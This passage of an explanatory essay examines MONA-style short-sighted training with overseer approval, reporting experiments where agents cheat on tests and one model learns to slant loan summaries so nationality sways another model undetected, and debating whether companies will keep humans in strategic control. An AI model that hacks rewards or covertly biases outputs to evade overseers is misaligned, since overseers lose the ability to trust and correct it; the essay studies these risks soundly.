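| MONA with an ideal overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

With the learned overseer, the agent did neither in about 88% of attempts. It never cheated, but this is not very reassuring, because an agent that can hardly push a box into a hole has little chance to cheat. Heath also trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each version once. Longer training might produce a competent agent, or one that cheats. For now, the result shows only that the ideal overseer's success did not carry over to a crude one.

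Farquhar and colleagues tested imperfect overseers in the grid puzzle by adding random errors to the approval and training the agent over horizons longer than one step. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without cheating. But worse overseers required longer horizons, and the agent cheated again when the horizon was too long.

The cheating also returned when the approval depended on outcomes. In one version of the loan experiment, a separate, fixed model made a decision from each summary, and the approval depended on whether that decision was correct. The model in training learned to slant its summaries so that nationality affected the other model's decisions without that model detecting it. A company that let its overseers use results from realistic simulations of the programme would risk the same problem.

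Ngo objected to short-sighted training on related grounds in 2020, and Filan (2025) put the objection to David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA. Suppose an AI system is writing a book, and an overseer judges the first paragraph by imagining how the book will turn out. If the overseer foresees a bestseller but doesn't realise that it will sell because it is effective propaganda, the overseer's approval rewards the first step of a harmful long-term plan. Lindner agreed that such a plan could score well, but thought training was much less likely to find it when no later reward reinforced it.

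Filan observed that the method is safest when the overseer either doesn't foresee the good-looking result at all or also sees what is wrong with it. Problems arise when the overseer can predict success but not how it will come about. Lindner thought this combination was uncommon in people, but accepted that a prediction market could have it. Traders betting on whether a drug will be approved don't need to ask whether the company will get approval honestly. A drug company's directors could also be in this position, because they often have forecasts of results without knowing in detail how the work will produce them.

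The size of each step matters too. MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, and the agent still has an incentive to make that step look good to the overseer. If the planner hands over a complete ten-year plan, that plan is a single step and could contain all the deception Dai worried about. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough that none could do unacceptable harm by itself. For the drug company, that means asking the planner what to do next and why, and approving one decision at a time.

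### What approval gives up

An agent trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less of the measured reward than one with ordinary training. That can make the agent better when the measure is faulty, as in the programming tests, but when the measure is right, the agent misses good strategies that the overseer can't recognise.

The paper's example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, and later considered it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would have found it very hard to learn. Filan was less sure. Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, so he thought a panel of strong players might have approved it after some reflection. He proposed training a Go program on the approval of a good amateur to find out how far it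 could surpass its overseer.

The method can produce agents better than their overseers at finding ideas. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each new position, the resulting agent does at least as well as the expert. Lindner gave the example of research proposals, which are often much easier to judge than to invent. A supervisor may recognise that a student's idea is excellent even if they could not have thought of it. Lindner expected that agents trained this way could be significantly better researchers than people, though perhaps not as capable as the best agents ordinary training could produce.

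A drug company would lose less information by ignoring outcomes than a Go program does. Go programs can learn from millions of finished games, each with a clear winner, while the company has few finished drug projects and would have to rely on expert judgement in any case. But experts are sometimes wrong in the cases that matter most. In the early 1980s, most specialists rejected the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, so a planner trained on their approval would have learned to avoid that idea.

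MONA therefore limits what training encourages the planner to do, but it leaves the hardest part of planning, judging distant consequences, to the overseer. If people are the overseers, no AI system has to be trained on ten-year results. If an AI system replaces them, the company has to explain how that system learned to judge such results. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, whose mistakes people can mostly still detect and correct. They also warn that an agent trained this way may still stumble on a harmful long-term strategy whose first steps happen to look good.

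### Whether people would keep the final choice

Drexler's design and MONA both work best with people in the central role, but companies may not keep them there. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo predicted strong pressure to remove them. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI system's strategic advice or another's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive. The separate systems would then merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

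Drexler nevertheless expected senior people to keep their authority. He distinguished tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, from strategic ones. Tactical decisions often have to be made faster than any human could make them, so competition favours giving them to AI. Strategic decisions allow more time, and an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A director in a hurry could choose from a short list by instinct and lose almost nothing. People can also approve a strategy in advance that includes very fast responses, as American nuclear strategy does.

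This shows that human choice need not take long, but it doesn't answer Ngo's point about quality. If the directors understand the options less well than the system that wrote them, their choice may be no better than its first recommendation, and sometimes worse. A rival that always follows the recommendation would then do slightly better on average. The directors' judgement would help only in the rare cases where the system had gone badly wrong, and only if they could recognise those cases.

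Drexler's prediction depends on people doubting that AI systems will reliably make the choices those people would want. Every year of good recommendations would weaken that doubt. He also makes an exception for leaders who lose the trust of someone more powerful, and a chief executive whose company is falling behind may well lose the trust of its shareholders. Ngo's prediction can fail too, because regulators may require human decisions, as they often do in medicine. If the law requires a person to approve every trial, no competitor gains an advantage by leaving that person out.

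The practice described earlier gives each side some support. In most of the deployed systems that researchers examined in 2025, people had fixed the sequence of tasks beforehand. For the 2026 proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, people left nearly all such decisions to agents. The lead of the 1,000-agent team reassigned most of its helpers about half an hour into the work. A team of mathematicians would have held a meeting to make such a strategic decision. When the work goes a thousand times faster, strategic decisions come faster too, leaving less of the spare time Drexler relied on.

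These conditions favoured handing over control, since Lean would reject a faulty proof and a wasted hour did little harm. Where the checks were weaker, as in the textbook translation, people intervened more. Neither case shows what a company would do with a decision that is both expensive and impossible to check for years. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler says that today's agents mostly organise work on particular tasks instead of pursuing goals of their own. But that describes how people use AI now, while its advice is still imperfect enough for their own judgement to help.

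A drug programme has slower decisions, stricter laws and worse feedback than a mathematical proof, and all three favour keeping the directors. The pressure to replace them with an automated planner would be greater in a lightly regulated business with quick results, where competitors would see within months if a rival had succeeded with one.
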